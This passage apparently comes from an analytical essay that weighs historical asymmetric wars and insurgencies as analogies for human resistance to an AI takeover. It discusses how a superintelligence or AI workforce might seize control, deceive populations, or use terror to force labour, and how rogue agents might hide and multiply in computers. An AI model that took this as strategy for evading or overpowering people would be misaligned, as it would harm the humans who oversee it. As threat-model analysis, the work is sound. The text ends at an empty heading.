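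The weaker side's success rate in Arreguín-Toft's data is 12 per cent or 64 per cent, depending on which of his wars one counts. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. A new case belongs to many groups of past cases, each with a different rate, and the data don't determine which group to use. It isn't clear that any of these groups is right for a war with an AI.

Both camps also tend to choose their examples after they know the outcome. Kokotajlo expected this criticism and replied that three men from one small region had conquered three empires within a few decades, which could hardly be a coincidence. He had also started with only Cortés and Pizarro in mind, guessed that similar things had happened elsewhere at about that time, and gone looking. He found Afonso, whom he had never heard of. That is better than hand-picking three cases, but he was still looking for a success.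 A fairer test would list every Spanish and Portuguese expedition of the period and count the failures too.

James Miller's precedents for an AI takeover include the Normans, the Manchus, the Bolsheviks and the East India Company, all of whom won. Miller wants to show that worries about superintelligence follow familiar patterns. A list of successes is enough for that, but it can't show how often takeover attempts succeed. The Bolsheviks took Petrograd in 1917 by seizing its bridges, stations and telephone exchanges, but when German communists rose in Berlin in January 1919, government troops crushed them within days.

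Supporters of resistance are just as selective. They talk about Vietnam and Afghanistan far more than about the Huks, communist guerrillas whom the Philippine government defeated in the early 1950s, or the ERP, a guerrilla group that Argentina destroyed in the 1970s.

### The wars that are missing

Even someone who counted every recorded war would have a biased sample. Lyall and Wilson found 105 insurgencies from before 1900, which they say is "surely an undercount", especially where governments destroyed the insurgents and their whole societies. They left out wars for which historians lack clear evidence about the casualties or the type of fighting. They also required at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 casualties on each side, so a war could be too one-sided to qualify. Between 1854 and 1864, killings, hunger and disease reduced the Yuki people of northern California from at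 least several thousand to a few hundred, while the Yuki killed very few settlers.

This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by the members that lasted long enough for someone to notice them. It makes resistance look more successful than it was. Suppose insurgents gained at least some of what they wanted in 21 of the 105 early wars. That is 20 per cent, close to the rate Lyall and Wilson report for the period before the First World War. If the list omits 50 wars in which the stronger side wiped the insurgents out, the true share is 21 out of 155, or about 14 per cent. If it omits 105, the share is 10 per cent.

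The gap does little to weaken Lyall and Wilson's argument. They want to explain why insurgents did so much better in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, and adding more nineteenth-century defeats would only widen that difference. The gap is a bigger problem for anyone using the record to estimate people's chances against an AI, because the missing wars are the ones in which the stronger side did what people most fear an AI would do.

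Failed conquerors can disappear from history too. In January 1493 Christopher Columbus left 39 men in a small fort on the island of Hispaniola. We know about them because he returned that November and learned that all of them had died.

### Comparing people with animals

Critics who reject human wars as a guide often prefer to compare humans with other species, where the differences in intelligence are large. Miller, for example, fears that a superintelligence would treat people as casually as people have treated animals.

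The comparison with animals assumes that an AI would be as far ahead of people as people are of other animals, and that a gap of that size would have the same effect. But people have advantages that no animal ever had against humans, though these might not be enough. People designed the AI, can study it while it is still weak, and can tell each other what they find, whereas chimpanzees cannot read our plans or warn chimpanzees on the other side of Africa.

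Miller also mentions invasive species such as rabbits in Australia and the brown tree snake on Guam. The snake wiped out most of Guam's native forest birds because they had no defences against it and few animals on the island would eat it, not because it outwitted them. These cases are weak evidence about the effects of intelligence, though they may be relevant to software that copies itself quickly. Intelligence also doesn't guarantee victory. In 1950 Australian scientists released a virus that killed most of the country's rabbits, but the survivors were resistant and their numbers recovered.

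### Aboriginal Australia and New Zealand

Miller also draws a comparison with the British colonisation of Australia, where the gap in technology and organisation was much wider than in most wars. Settlers took the land, changed its plants and animals, and gave almost no weight to what Aboriginal people wanted. Miller thinks an AI could gradually put all of humanity in that position.

Estimates of the Aboriginal population when the British arrived in Australia in 1788 range from about 300,000 to more than a million. By 1900, disease, killing and hunger had reduced it to roughly 100,000. Armed resistance continued for more than a century as the frontier moved across the continent. Today about a million Australians are Indigenous, but they did not regain control and live under a state that the settlers founded.

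This case is a good model for a war with an AI only if humanity would be as divided and poorly armed as the Aboriginal peoples, who lived in hundreds of separate groups and had no guns. The AI would also have to have little use for human labour. Aboriginal workers had some leverage in northern Australia, where cattle stations depended on them. In 1966 Gurindji stockmen and their families walked off the Wave Hill station, and in 1975 the government gave them a lease on part of the land.

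*Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, an online essay by a non-historian, compares Australia with New Zealand. The Māori had bought firearms, built sophisticated fortifications, and sometimes held off larger British forces. They were also useful trading partners, and the British could negotiate with their chiefs. In 1840 many of those chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, although its English version gave away much more sovereignty than its Māori version. The Māori still lost most of their land, but they kept more than Aboriginal Australians did and had a stronger legal position.

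Comparing Britain's colonisation of Australia and New Zealand is more informative than studying either alone, because the same empire was involved in both. But several things differed at once. Britain colonised New Zealand about fifty years later, when slavery had ended in its empire and the treatment of Aboriginal people had become an embarrassment. The comparison suggests which factors might have helped the Māori but can't show how much each one mattered.

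### A war that people might not notice

In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) thinks military strategy itself may be useless against an AI far more capable than humans. He expects conventional thinking to remain useful while countries race to build such an AI, but argues that once people are fighting the AI, the philosophies of war developed so far "will not be relevant".

Western strategists have mostly focused on destroying armies and breaking a society's will to fight. Zweibelson expects an AI to attack people's shared sense of what is real. It could flood people with convincing falsehoods while it crashed markets and disabled infrastructure, until they no longer knew whether they were at war or who was attacking them. He calls this "phantasmal war". Soldiers might never leave their barracks, and a human resistance might lose without realising it.

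Zweibelson is right that success against human enemies does not guarantee success against an AI, but he overstates how different such a war would be from past ones. He makes an exception for Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese strategist who taught that war is based on deception, so at least one theory of human war would still be useful. Past wars also include large-scale deceptions. In 1944 the Allies faked an army group in south-east England, and the Germans kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the Normandy landings.

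His description of total deception is also nearly impossible to test, because he predicts that a defeated society would see no sign of its defeat. And he uses an analogy himself, comparing people facing such an AI to isolated hunter-gatherers suddenly moved into high-rise apartments in Singapore or New York.

### What an analogy can carry over

The objection is right that past wars can't be used to calculate the odds of beating an AI. But an analogy can support a conclusion about causes even when it can't support one about success rates. Toxicologists don't assume that a poison will kill the same share of people as of mice. But if they know that it kills mice by stopping their cells from using oxygen, they have good reason to think it will kill people too, because human cells also need oxygen.

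The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an analogical argument as one that uses known similarities between two things to support the conclusion that they are similar in some further way. Such arguments can support a conclusion but never make it certain, and they give little support unless the known similarities are related to what caused the outcome.

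A lesson from a past war is useful here if its cause would also affect an AI. Rulers who depended on their subjects' labour often had to make concessions when those subjects refused to work, and an AI that needed human electricians would be dependent in the same way. French voters' weariness with the war helped the Algerians, but an AI might not answer to any voters.

The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) explains that anyone who draws a historical analogy makes a claim about which factors mattered and which differences can be ignored. People often don't examine that claim because analogies are so persuasive. The article cites a study in which analogies shifted public opinion on foreign policy by about 7 per cent.

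The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong says in *Beware of Munich* (2021) that historical analogies have generally misled policymakers because they draw attention to similarities and hide crucial differences. At Munich in 1938, Britain agreed to let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. When President Lyndon Johnson was deciding whether to send a large force to Vietnam, he wrote to himself, "To give in = another Munich." Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly told him that it was not. The lesson of Munich also depends on the unproven assumption that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler. The conquest argument has a similar weakness when it assumes that Cortés would have won without smallpox.

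Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught at Harvard, thought that leaders would use analogies whatever scholars said, so they tried to teach leaders to use them better. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) summarises their method. Leaders first list what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. They then list how the present resembles the past case and how it differs. May thought that anyone who couldn't find at least three similarities and three differences needed to discuss the case further.

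In both the Vietnam War and a conflict with an AI workforce, the stronger side has better technology, its opponents live among a large population, and it has other uses for its resources. But the AI has no voters and no distant homeland to withdraw to, and it would stop working without human labour. The first two differences make the AI harder to defeat than the United States was, while the third makes it easier. It is unclear whether any outside power would help the humans, as China and the Soviet Union helped North Vietnam.

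Neustadt and May also recommended "Alexander's question", which asks what new evidence would change a presumption. *Cortes, AI risk, and the dynamics of competing conquerors* lists the assumptions behind its analogy, which makes the question fairly easy to answer. One assumption is that no AI quickly becomes overwhelmingly powerful, so evidence of such a jump would undermine the comparison. The political scientist Alexander George says that drawing lessons from a single case is dangerous, which is a reason to ask the same questions about several cases.

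### Four questions

Four questions cover most of the causes that could carry over from past wars to a conflict with an AI. Could the stronger side be worn down? Could it find its opponents? Did it need them? Did the weaker side have warning, unity and help? The answers below are rough, and historians would dispute some of them.

| Stronger side | Could it be worn down? | Could it find its opponents? | Did it need them? | Did they have warning, unity and help? |
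|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniards and their allies in Mexico | Not in time | Yes, in a besieged city | Yes, as workers and taxpayers | Little warning, deep divisions |
| Britain in Australia | No | Usually, in the end | Little, except in some industries | Little warning, no common front, no foreign ally |
| Soviet Union in Lithuania | Not by the partisans | Yes, after several years | Partly, as workers | Broad support at home, very little help from abroad |
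| United States in Vietnam | Yes | Often not | Yes, to support the government in the South | Strong organisation and a great deal of foreign help |

All of these questions can be asked whether or not the stronger side is human. The fourth covers even Zweibelson's invisible war, which is an extreme case of having no warning.

Rogue agents would be the weaker side, so the questions must be reversed. Could the agents wear people down, could people find them, and would the agents have help? It also matters whether people need the AI. A bank or hospital that relied on AI agents might hesitate to switch them off, even if it suspected it had lost control of some of them.

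## Can a stronger side that does not hold back be worn down?

Guerrillas leave their farms, families and towns within the enemy's reach while they fight. Arreguín-Toft points out that this makes sense only if the enemy won't destroy what they leave behind, so guerrilla warfare must "presuppose a certain level of moral restraint" in the attacker. An attacker without scruples can destroy both the refuge and the popular support that guerrillas depend on. Guerrilla warfare can become ruinous against an occupier that means to destroy a whole people, because everyone the guerrillas are fighting for may be killed.

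Vietnam, the favourite example of people who believe resistance can work, fits this limit. The United States dropped more bombs on Indochina than all sides dropped in the Second World War. But in 1967 its defence secretary, Robert McNamara, concluded that pushing North Vietnam to its breaking point would mean something close to genocide, and the Americans stopped short of that. The Vietnamese outlasted an enemy that did them enormous harm but was not willing to kill as many people as it would have taken to break them.

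### Forests and farms

In the Murid War of 1830–59, Muslim peoples of the Caucasus fought the Russian empire. *Empire and Mountains* describes mountain and forest warfare as two of the hardest kinds for an invading army, and the Russians faced both. Chechen fighters struck Russian columns and disappeared into the beech forests before the Russians could respond. The defenders' mountain forts could withstand almost anything except heavy artillery. So the Russians cut down trees until they had nearly deforested Chechnya. By 1859 they could bring up their heavy artillery, and resistance soon collapsed.

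This took almost thirty years, and Russia did not rely on force alone. Arreguín-Toft also lists the war among the few unequal conflicts in which conciliation, such as bribes, amnesties or a share of power, affected the outcome. The rebels' leader, Shamil, surrendered and lived in comfortable exile. Russia treated the Circassians, further west, far more harshly. It wanted their land for settlers, and by 1864 its army had driven most of them into the Ottoman Empire. Hundreds of thousands died or left, and only a small minority stayed.

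After the British captured Bloemfontein, one of the two Boer capitals, in March 1900, the Boer commanders were almost evenly split over whether to surrender. According to Arreguín-Toft, the deciding factor in favour of guerrilla war was their faith in British civility. The British then burned some 30,000 farms and put civilians in overcrowded camps, where disease spread. Cartwright, in *British Concentration Camps in the Boer War*, puts the deaths at up to 28,000 Boers, four-fifths of them children, and 20,000 Black Africans. The British did not intend these deaths, but they deliberately destroyed what the guerrillas and their families lived on.

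In May 1902 sixty Boer delegates met at Vereeniging and voted 54 to six to accept Britain's terms. *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* (Downes, 2007) uses the Boer War to challenge the common belief that violence against civilians defeats guerrillas only if it is selective. The delegates' reasons partly support Downes. History Today's *The Peace of Vereeniging* reports that they worried about their women and children, though less about those in the British camps than about those who had stayed with the men in the field. The historian Pretorius lists seven pressures on the delegates, including the deaths in the camps but also a lack of supplies, a growing threat from Black South Africans and the realisation that Britain could not be beaten.

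The Boers soon recovered much of what they had lost. Britain restored self-government to the Transvaal within five years, and in 1910 the former Boer general Louis Botha became the first prime minister of a united South Africa, which denied most of its Black people the vote. Arreguín-Toft argues that barbarism can win a war but always backfires on a conqueror who wants lasting political control. His warning applies only to a conqueror who wants to govern the survivors, whereas Russia could settle the Circassians' valleys without their consent.

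### The Warsaw Ghetto, 1943

Nazi Germany meant to kill the Jews of Warsaw, not to gain their obedience or land. In 1940 it began forcing them into a walled ghetto, which held more than 400,000 people at its height. In the summer of 1942 the Germans deported about 265,000 of them to the extermination camp at Treblinka. Perhaps 55,000 remained by the following spring.

When German troops came to clear the Warsaw ghetto on 19 April 1943, about 750 fighters resisted them, mostly with pistols and home-made grenades. The SS commander, Jürgen Stroop, used an average of some 2,000 men a day, with armoured vehicles and artillery. *People Have Always Fought Back*, a blog post signed "A.", quotes an essay that says the Germans failed to win by fighting alone and took three weeks to subdue the fighters, by setting fire to the ghetto. Some 13,000 Jews died. Stroop reported 16 German dead, a figure he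 had reason to understate. Marek Edelman, who took over command of the main Jewish fighting group during the rising, put it at 300, which would still mean that more than 40 Jews died for every German.

The Germans sent most of the other inhabitants to labour camps. That November the SS shot about 42,000 Jewish prisoners in the Lublin area in two days, even though they had been working for the German war effort. Many of the prisoners were from Warsaw.

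Few of the fighters expected to win or even to live. Edelman later said they wanted to choose the time and place of their deaths. The group's first commander, Mordechai Anielewicz, wrote in his last letter that seeing Jews defend themselves had been the dream of his life. They achieved what they set out to do, and casualty figures are the wrong way to judge the rising. But it did not save the ghetto and barely slowed the genocide.

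Some in the ghetto had hoped for more. When fighters resisted a smaller deportation in January 1943, the Germans stopped after a few days. They had probably planned to take only about 8,000 people, and they took at least 5,000, but many people thought resistance had forced them to stop. The three months before the Germans returned did give the inhabitants time to build bunkers and find weapons.

Very little help came from outside. Couriers smuggled money into Poland from Jewish organisations in New York for the Bund, a Jewish socialist party. The Bund's links with Polish socialists also helped it bring in some arms. The Polish underground supplied several dozen pistols and some explosives. The Allied governments knew about the genocide but sent no help to the ghetto. In May the Bund's representative in the Polish parliament in exile killed himself in London to protest against the world's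 indifference.

### Warsaw, 1944

The Polish Home Army, a much larger underground force, rose in the same city on 1 August 1944, and it did hope to win. Soviet troops were approaching from the east, and its leaders wanted to take the capital first, so that Poles loyal to their government in London would be in charge when the Soviets arrived. The Home Army had around 40,000 members in the city but weapons for only a small share of them. Its leaders expected the fighting to last about a week, but it lasted 63 days.

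Hitler and the SS leader Heinrich Himmler ordered their forces to kill all the inhabitants of Warsaw and level the city. In the district of Wola, German units murdered at least 30,000 civilians in about a week. Their commander, Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, then restricted the killing, partly because the massacres kept his troops from advancing and gave the Poles every reason to fight on. Even this enemy curbed its massacres when they got in the way of winning, but it went on shelling, bombing and expelling the population.

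British, Polish and South African crews flew supplies in from Italy, with heavy losses. On 18 September more than 100 American bombers dropped containers over the city, but most landed in areas the Germans held. Stalin had refused for weeks to let such flights use Soviet airfields. Soviet troops stopped on the other side of the river, and Polish units under Soviet command crossed it but could not hold their positions. Historians still disagree about how much of the halt was due to exhaustion and how much to Stalin wanting the Germans to destroy the Home Army.

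The Home Army surrendered on 2 October. About 16,000 of its fighters and 150,000 to 200,000 civilians had died. Estimates of German losses run from about 2,000 dead to 17,000 dead and missing. With Soviet troops across the river, the Germans wanted the fighting to end and agreed to treat the captured fighters as prisoners of war. They then expelled the remaining inhabitants and demolished much of what still stood. The Soviet army entered the ruins in January 1945, and Poles did not regain control of their country until 1989.

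Both risings tied down German troops while Germany was fighting a world war, but neither came close to exhausting the Germans. The Germans suffered much heavier losses in the second rising, and its fighters won better terms for themselves, but far more civilians died.

### Survival without victory

A Jewish group in the forests of what is now western Belarus aimed instead to save Jewish lives. After the Germans and their helpers murdered much of the Bielski family in 1941, the brothers Tuvia, Asael and Zus hid in the woods and took in Jews who had escaped from nearby ghettos. Tuvia, who led the group, said he would rather save one old Jewish woman than kill ten German soldiers. He accepted people who could not fight, although other partisans often turned them away.

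By the summer of 1944 the group had about 1,200 members, most of them women, children and older people. They had workshops, a bakery and a small hospital. They got food from local farmers, sometimes by force, and an alliance with Soviet partisans helped protect them. When thousands of German troops searched the forest in 1943, the group escaped into the swamps. About 50 members died during the war, and nearly all the rest survived.

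The Bielskis did some fighting and stayed alive until the Soviet army arrived in 1944, but they did not wear the Germans down. It helped them that the Germans had a vast front to defend and could not keep thousands of men in one forest for long. People hiding from an AI with no other war to fight would lack that advantage.

### Do attacks on civilians work?

Political scientists have studied less extreme attacks in much more detail, with conflicting results. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) explains why such attacks might backfire. Selective violence targets people suspected of helping insurgents, which gives everyone else a reason to stay out of the fight. When violence is indiscriminate and targets whole places or groups, people are in danger whether or not they take part, so they may be safer joining the insurgents.

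A study of more than 10,000 hamlets in South Vietnam in the second half of 1969 compared those that were bombed with those that were not. It used American officers' ratings of who controlled each hamlet, on a five-point scale, and pilots' reports of where the bombs fell. Among hamlets that the insurgents fully controlled in July, 74 per cent of those bombed in September were still fully under their control in December, compared with 51 per cent of those not bombed. Among hamlets under moderate insurgent control, 39 per cent of those bombed had become contested or moved to the government's side, compared with about half of those not bombed.

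The Americans bombed most where the insurgents were strongest, so the bombing might have been a result of insurgent strength rather than its cause. Kocher and colleagues therefore accounted for who controlled the surrounding district and used several statistical methods meant to separate cause from effect. They still found that bombing helped the insurgents. The economists Dell and Querubin reached a similar conclusion using a different method. The algorithm the Americans used to target air strikes rounded its scores, so two nearly identical hamlets could fall on opposite sides of a threshold and receive different amounts of bombing. Comparing such hamlets, Dell and Querubin found that more bombing led to more military and political activity by the insurgents.

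In Chechnya the effect seems to have been the opposite. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) examined 159 Russian artillery strikes on populated places between 2000 and 2005, which killed at least 265 people. One Russian base fired at random times as a matter of doctrine, and drunk or careless soldiers carried out many of the strikes from the other, so the choice of targets was close to random. The shells hit 73 places and missed 74 others within range.

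Lyall matched the place hit in each strike with a similar place that the Russians had not shelled, and counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after. The average fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled places and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. Attacks therefore fell by 0.51 more in the shelled places, which is 24 per cent of their original level. Attacks did not rise in neighbouring villages, so the fighters had apparently not just moved there.

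One critic, in Duck of Minerva's *The Logic of Violence in Counterinsurgency* (2009), doubted that the shelling was truly random. *Random or Retributive?* (2016) argues that a short-term, local drop in attacks doesn't show that indiscriminate violence works overall. Lyall himself warned against using a 90-day result to predict who wins a war.

The two main studies also measure different things. Kocher and colleagues point out that a village may see few attacks because the insurgents already control it completely, so fewer attacks need not mean weaker insurgents. They suggest that the insurgents' organisation also mattered. Chechen fighters belonged to small village groups, and their neighbours could press them to stop fighting. The Viet Cong had a strict hierarchy and support from North Vietnam, so villagers had much less influence over them.

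Neither study shows what would happen if an attacker tried to kill everyone. Bombing can drive people into a resistance movement only if they survive and the movement still exists. People in the Warsaw Ghetto had the strongest possible reason to fight, because they knew the Germans would kill them whatever they did, but the fighters had almost no weapons.

On the other hand, very brutal armies have lost when the weaker side had a powerful ally next door. During the Soviet war in Afghanistan, about a million Afghans died and some five million fled abroad, but the fighters had a refuge in Pakistan and weapons from the United States. In 1971 the Pakistani army killed at least hundreds of thousands of people in what is now Bangladesh, killings that Military Strategy Magazine lists among the worst crimes in history. India invaded that December, and the Pakistani forces surrendered within two weeks.

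### When strong sides attack civilians

Armies do not always attack civilians, even when they could. Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, analysed wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found two main reasons why armies attack civilians. One is being desperate to win a long and costly war and save their own soldiers' lives. The other is wanting to annex territory when they see the people living there as a threat.

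The first reason might matter little to an AI. If people destroyed one of its copies, it could start another from a backup and lose only what that copy had learned since. It could also win so quickly that it never became desperate. But the second reason could apply to an AI that wanted land for factories and power stations and expected the people there to sabotage them.

Relying on machines does not in itself seem to make armies more brutal. In *Rage and the Machines?*, Mehrl (2023) compared the number of armoured vehicles governments had per 100 soldiers with civilian deaths in conflicts from 1989 to 2016. Governments with more armoured vehicles did not kill more civilians, but the rebels fighting them did. Mehrl argues that civilians shift their support to the side that looks likely to win, and weakened rebels then use violence to get food and stop people from informing on them. A human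 resistance that was losing to an AI might turn on other people in the same way. Mehrl adds that the argument about governments may not hold when a government's aim is ethnic cleansing.

Hazelton's *The Hearts and Minds Fallacy* disputes the view that governments defeat insurgents by reforming and governing well. If she is right, people could hate an AI's rule and still fail to end it.

### What could count as a cost to an AI

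According to Arreguín-Toft, the main risks for a government that uses barbarism are opposition at home and intervention from abroad. An AI in control of most of the world might face neither, but resistance could still destroy some of its equipment and slow it down. Whether those losses wore it down would depend on how fast it was growing.

Suppose the AI's stock of machines and factories would grow by a fraction *g* each year without attacks, and people destroy a fraction *d* of the enlarged stock at the end of each year. The stock is then multiplied by (1 + *g*)(1 − *d*) every year. To stop it from growing, people must destroy at least *g*/(1 + *g*) of the enlarged stock each year. The table also shows the effect of destroying 10 per cent every year for ten years.

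| Yearly growth without attacks | Share people must destroy each year to stop growth | Size after ten years of 10% losses (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.9% | 0.47 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.90 |
| 30% | 23% | 4.8 |
| 100% | 50% | 357 |

Under attack, an AI whose industry grew no faster than today's world economy would lose more than half of that industry in ten years. An industry that doubled every year would reach 1,000 times its original size in ten years without attacks, and attacks would delay this by less than two years. These figures are based on the assumption that people could keep up the same rate of damage as the AI grew, which favours the resistance. But they may understate the damage because they count all equipment alike, and the loss of one rare machine could hold up many others.

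Rivals could make even small losses matter to an AI. If several AIs of similar strength were competing, one that spent a tenth of its resources on fighting people might fall behind the others. It might then prefer to leave people alone, as the Germans gave up searching the Bielskis' forest when they needed their troops elsewhere. But an AI with a rival could also become more ruthless if it feared that people would help the other side.

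The AI's own values could restrain it too. It might seize power and still refuse to kill because some of its developers' training against killing had lasted. Greenblatt's guess that an AI would probably have some small reason to keep people alive lends this some support. People could then resist for as long as they liked, but the AI could still disarm them, confine them or keep them away from its factories, so they would survive without regaining control. They would also find it hard to know in advance whether such an AI would hold back, and the Boers suffered heavily for guessing wrong about the British.

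A self-sufficient superintelligence would be the hardest opponent to wear down, because sabotage would delay it only slightly if it grew quickly. Judging by wars in which human armies did not hold back, people would have little hope of outlasting it unless it had rivals or scruples. Some might survive for a time, as the Bielskis did.

An AI workforce would be much more vulnerable, because it could not quickly replace chips, transformers or power lines without people to make and install them. Needing those people would also give the AI a practical reason for restraint, but would not guarantee it. The SS, for example, shot tens of thousands of prisoners whose work Germany could have used. A clever AI would be less likely to make that mistake, but it might use terror to make people work, as occupiers have often done successfully.

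Against rogue agents, people would be the stronger side and would have to decide how far to hold back. They would have few moral objections to deleting hostile programs, but the agents would be hiding in computers that people use. People could remove that refuge by shutting the computers down, much as the Russians felled the forests of Chechnya, but shutting down enough of them could stop people's own hospitals, banks and power grids from working. Deleting copies one at a time might not be enough either. If the agents doubled in number every week, people would have to find and delete half of them each week just to keep the number steady.

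## Can fighters stay hidden, in cities and among civilians?

Russia could cut down the forests of Chechnya, but guerrillas usually have better cover among civilians, who look, dress and talk as they do. The difficulty of telling fighters from civilians is called the identification problem. The political scientists Jonathan Caverley and Todd Sechser, whom Mehrl quotes, say an army that cannot solve it must either use violence indiscriminately and lose the population's support, or let enemy fighters operate almost unpunished. If an AI had the same difficulty, people might hold out against it for a long time despite its greater strength.

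### Armies that lived off the land

Lyall and Wilson blame vehicles for the decline in states' success against insurgents. Until the First World War, soldiers on campaign got most of their supplies from the local population, by buying, demanding or stealing them. They were often brutal, but they dealt with local people every day, so they learned who ran each village and who hated whom. They could then punish selectively and recruit one faction against another. A modern army brings its fuel and spare parts from home, and in Iraq the Americans imported their fast food too. Many of its soldiers spend their time driving and repairing machines, and they live on large, isolated bases, so they learn little about the people around them. Lyall and Wilson call this "information starvation". An army without local knowledge punishes people indiscriminately, which can help the insurgents, as American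 bombing did in Vietnam.

They tested this on their 286 insurgencies, fought between 1800 and 2005. They counted a state as winning if it destroyed the movement or conceded nothing, drawing if it met some of the insurgents' demands, and losing if it met nearly all of them. If draws count as losses, great powers won 81 per cent of these wars before the First World War and 40 per cent afterwards. Other states' win rate fell from 80 to 33 per cent.

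They measured mechanisation by dividing the number of soldiers in each army before the war by its number of tanks and other armoured vehicles. The most mechanised quarter of armies had at most 108 soldiers per vehicle, and the least mechanised quarter had more than 834. The table shows how much each factor changed the state's chance of winning when the others stayed the same.

| Factor | Change in the state's chance of winning | 95% range |
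|---|---|---|
| Army in the most mechanised quarter, not the least (1918–2005) | −50% | −89% to −7% |
| Insurgents had both foreign aid and a refuge next door, not neither (1918–2005) | −87% | −119% to −52% |
| State was a foreign occupier (1918–2005) | −59% | −86% to −27% |
| State used more than 25 helicopters (1945–2005) | −58% | −92% to −22% |

A probability can't fall by more than 100 per cent, so the ranges are approximate. The range for mechanisation is so wide that the effect could be slight or very large. The helicopter result is also hard to interpret, because a government may send helicopters to a war that is already going badly.

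Outside support had the largest effect in the table. A state with a 60 per cent chance of beating insurgents who had no help would have about an 8 per cent chance against insurgents with both kinds of support. In wars since 1945 the reduction was smaller, at 68 per cent. Some of the effect may be because foreign governments prefer to back movements that already look likely to succeed.

Before 1918, states with more people, industry and soldiers won more often, but after 1918 this measure of power no longer predicted who won. Rough terrain made no measurable difference in either period, although Lyall and Wilson measured roughness only by average altitude, so a high, flat plateau would count as rough.

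### Two divisions in northern Iraq

These statistics can't show whether mechanised armies lost because they lacked information. Lyall and Wilson therefore compared two American divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division had one tank or armoured vehicle for every ten soldiers, while the 101st Air Assault Division had one vehicle for every 68, most of them unarmoured.

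The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot and often with Iraqi forces. The task force that included the 4th had 35,000 soldiers to the 101st's 20,000, but it averaged only 169 patrols a day, less than half as many per soldier, and mostly in vehicles. A soldier in the 101st said that "it's impossible to conduct 'eye/hand' contact at 20-30 miles an hour". The 101st also opened a telephone tip line and built formal ties with tribal leaders. The 4th relied on shows of force and was slow to notice the insurgency that grew around it in the summer of 2003.

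Lyall and Wilson call this evidence suggestive. They surveyed only 25 soldiers and marines, and Wilson had been chief of plans for the 101st. The 4th's task was also harder in one respect, because its area included Saddam Hussein's home region.

The 101st's success did not last. Near the end of its tour, Iraqis stopped giving it information because they did not yet trust the soldiers who would replace it. A much smaller force took over Mosul, the main city in the division's area. That November, insurgents overran police stations there and most of the police deserted. Informers take a risk that makes sense only if the army they help will stay and protect them.

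### Doubts about the vehicles

In *Civilian Defense Forces, Tribal Groups, and Counterinsurgency Outcomes*, Peić (2013) rechecked 131 of the wars since 1945 and changed the recorded outcomes of 17. For example, Lyall and Wilson had counted the Bosnian war as a victory for the Bosnian government, although the Serb rebels gained a largely self-governing territory covering about half the country. After these corrections, mechanised armies still did somewhat worse, but the difference could have been due to chance. On a second list of 86 insurgencies, armies that were more mechanised did better.

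MacDonald attributes the decline to politics (see the account of colonial wars above). Lyall and Wilson can reply that mechanised armies did worse than less mechanised ones even within the same decade, when the political climate was much the same. That reply is weaker if Peić's corrections are right.

How an army uses its vehicles may matter more than how many it has. *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* describes an American armoured brigade that arrived in Ramadi, Iraq, in 2006, when insurgents held most of the city and were making nearly 100 attacks a day. The brigade used its tanks to clear the insurgents out, then set up 12 outposts and sent more soldiers out on foot. Violence fell steadily over nine months. Van Wie, the infantry officer who wrote the paper, concludes that armour helps most while insurgents are strong, and that information from civilians becomes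 decisive once the remaining fighters blend into the population.

Even critics of the theory about vehicles accept that local knowledge matters. Peić found that a state's predicted chance of winning rose from 54 to 83 per cent when it armed local civilians, who knew the area and could recognise strangers, to guard their own villages. The result depends heavily on his statistical adjustments. Before them, states with such forces won 48 per cent of their wars, compared with 47 per cent for states without them. He argues that governments armed civilians mainly in longer and bloodier wars, which hid the benefit. He also confirmed on both lists that outside support helped insurgents.

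### Three battles for Grozny

Fighting in cities is hard for both sides because fighters and civilians are packed together and an attacker can't see inside the buildings. Oliker (2001), in *Russia's Chechen Wars 1994-2000*, reports that Soviet planners thought an attacker needed four to six times as many troops as the defender to take a city. On New Year's Eve 1994, about 6,000 Russian troops tried to enter Grozny, the capital of Chechnya, which had declared independence. Estimates of the number of defenders range from 1,000 to 10,000, so the Russians may have outnumbered them six to one or been outnumbered.

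A month earlier, Chechen forces had destroyed 20 of the 42 tanks in a covert Russian-backed attack on the city, according to *Welcome to Hell* (2025). The government in Moscow still expected a show of force to be enough, according to *Line of Sight* (2022), a Canadian Army publication. Within hours, the defenders had trapped Russian units in the streets. Communications were so bad that Russian troops and aircraft often attacked their own side. One participant quoted by Oliker thought such friendly fire caused as much as 60 per cent of Russian casualties in Chechnya.

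Russia then shelled and bombed its way through the city. *Tactical Observations from the Grozny Experience*, a US Army thesis, dates the end of the battle to 13 February 1995. Some estimates put civilian deaths above 20,000. Many of the dead were ethnic Russians, who had no relatives in the Chechen villages to take them in.

Russian troops held Grozny for the next year and a half without gaining control of its people. On 6 August 1996 about 1,500 Chechen fighters slipped back into the city and cut off a garrison of perhaps 12,000. About 500 Russian troops died, and Russia agreed to a settlement within the month and withdrew its army. The fighters could not have won if Russia had been determined to stay, but the war had become very unpopular with Russians.

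Russia returned to Grozny in 1999 with better plans, a single command and much tighter control of the press, which kept the public on its side. It also tried to avoid street fighting. AFCEA, an American association for military communications, notes that Russia treated the city's infrastructure as expendable. *But the Russians won, after all!* (Ford, 2007) describes four months of bombardment that killed perhaps 5,000 civilians and drove out 230,000 people. The fighters survived much of it in tunnels and bunkers, and Russian soldiers still had to fight for the city when they went in. But the fighters could not hold the city, and they broke out around the end of January 2000, lost many men in minefields and made for the mountains.

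After bombardment drove the fighters out of Grozny, the insurgency went on for most of the next decade. Moscow handed much of the fighting to Chechens under the Kadyrov family, many of them former rebels. They knew the fighters' relatives and villages, and Russia needed their help to find those who remained. Lyall, cited by Peić, found that Chechen recruits suppressed attacks more effectively than Russian troops did. Russia formally ended its operation in 2009.

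### Mosul, 2016–17

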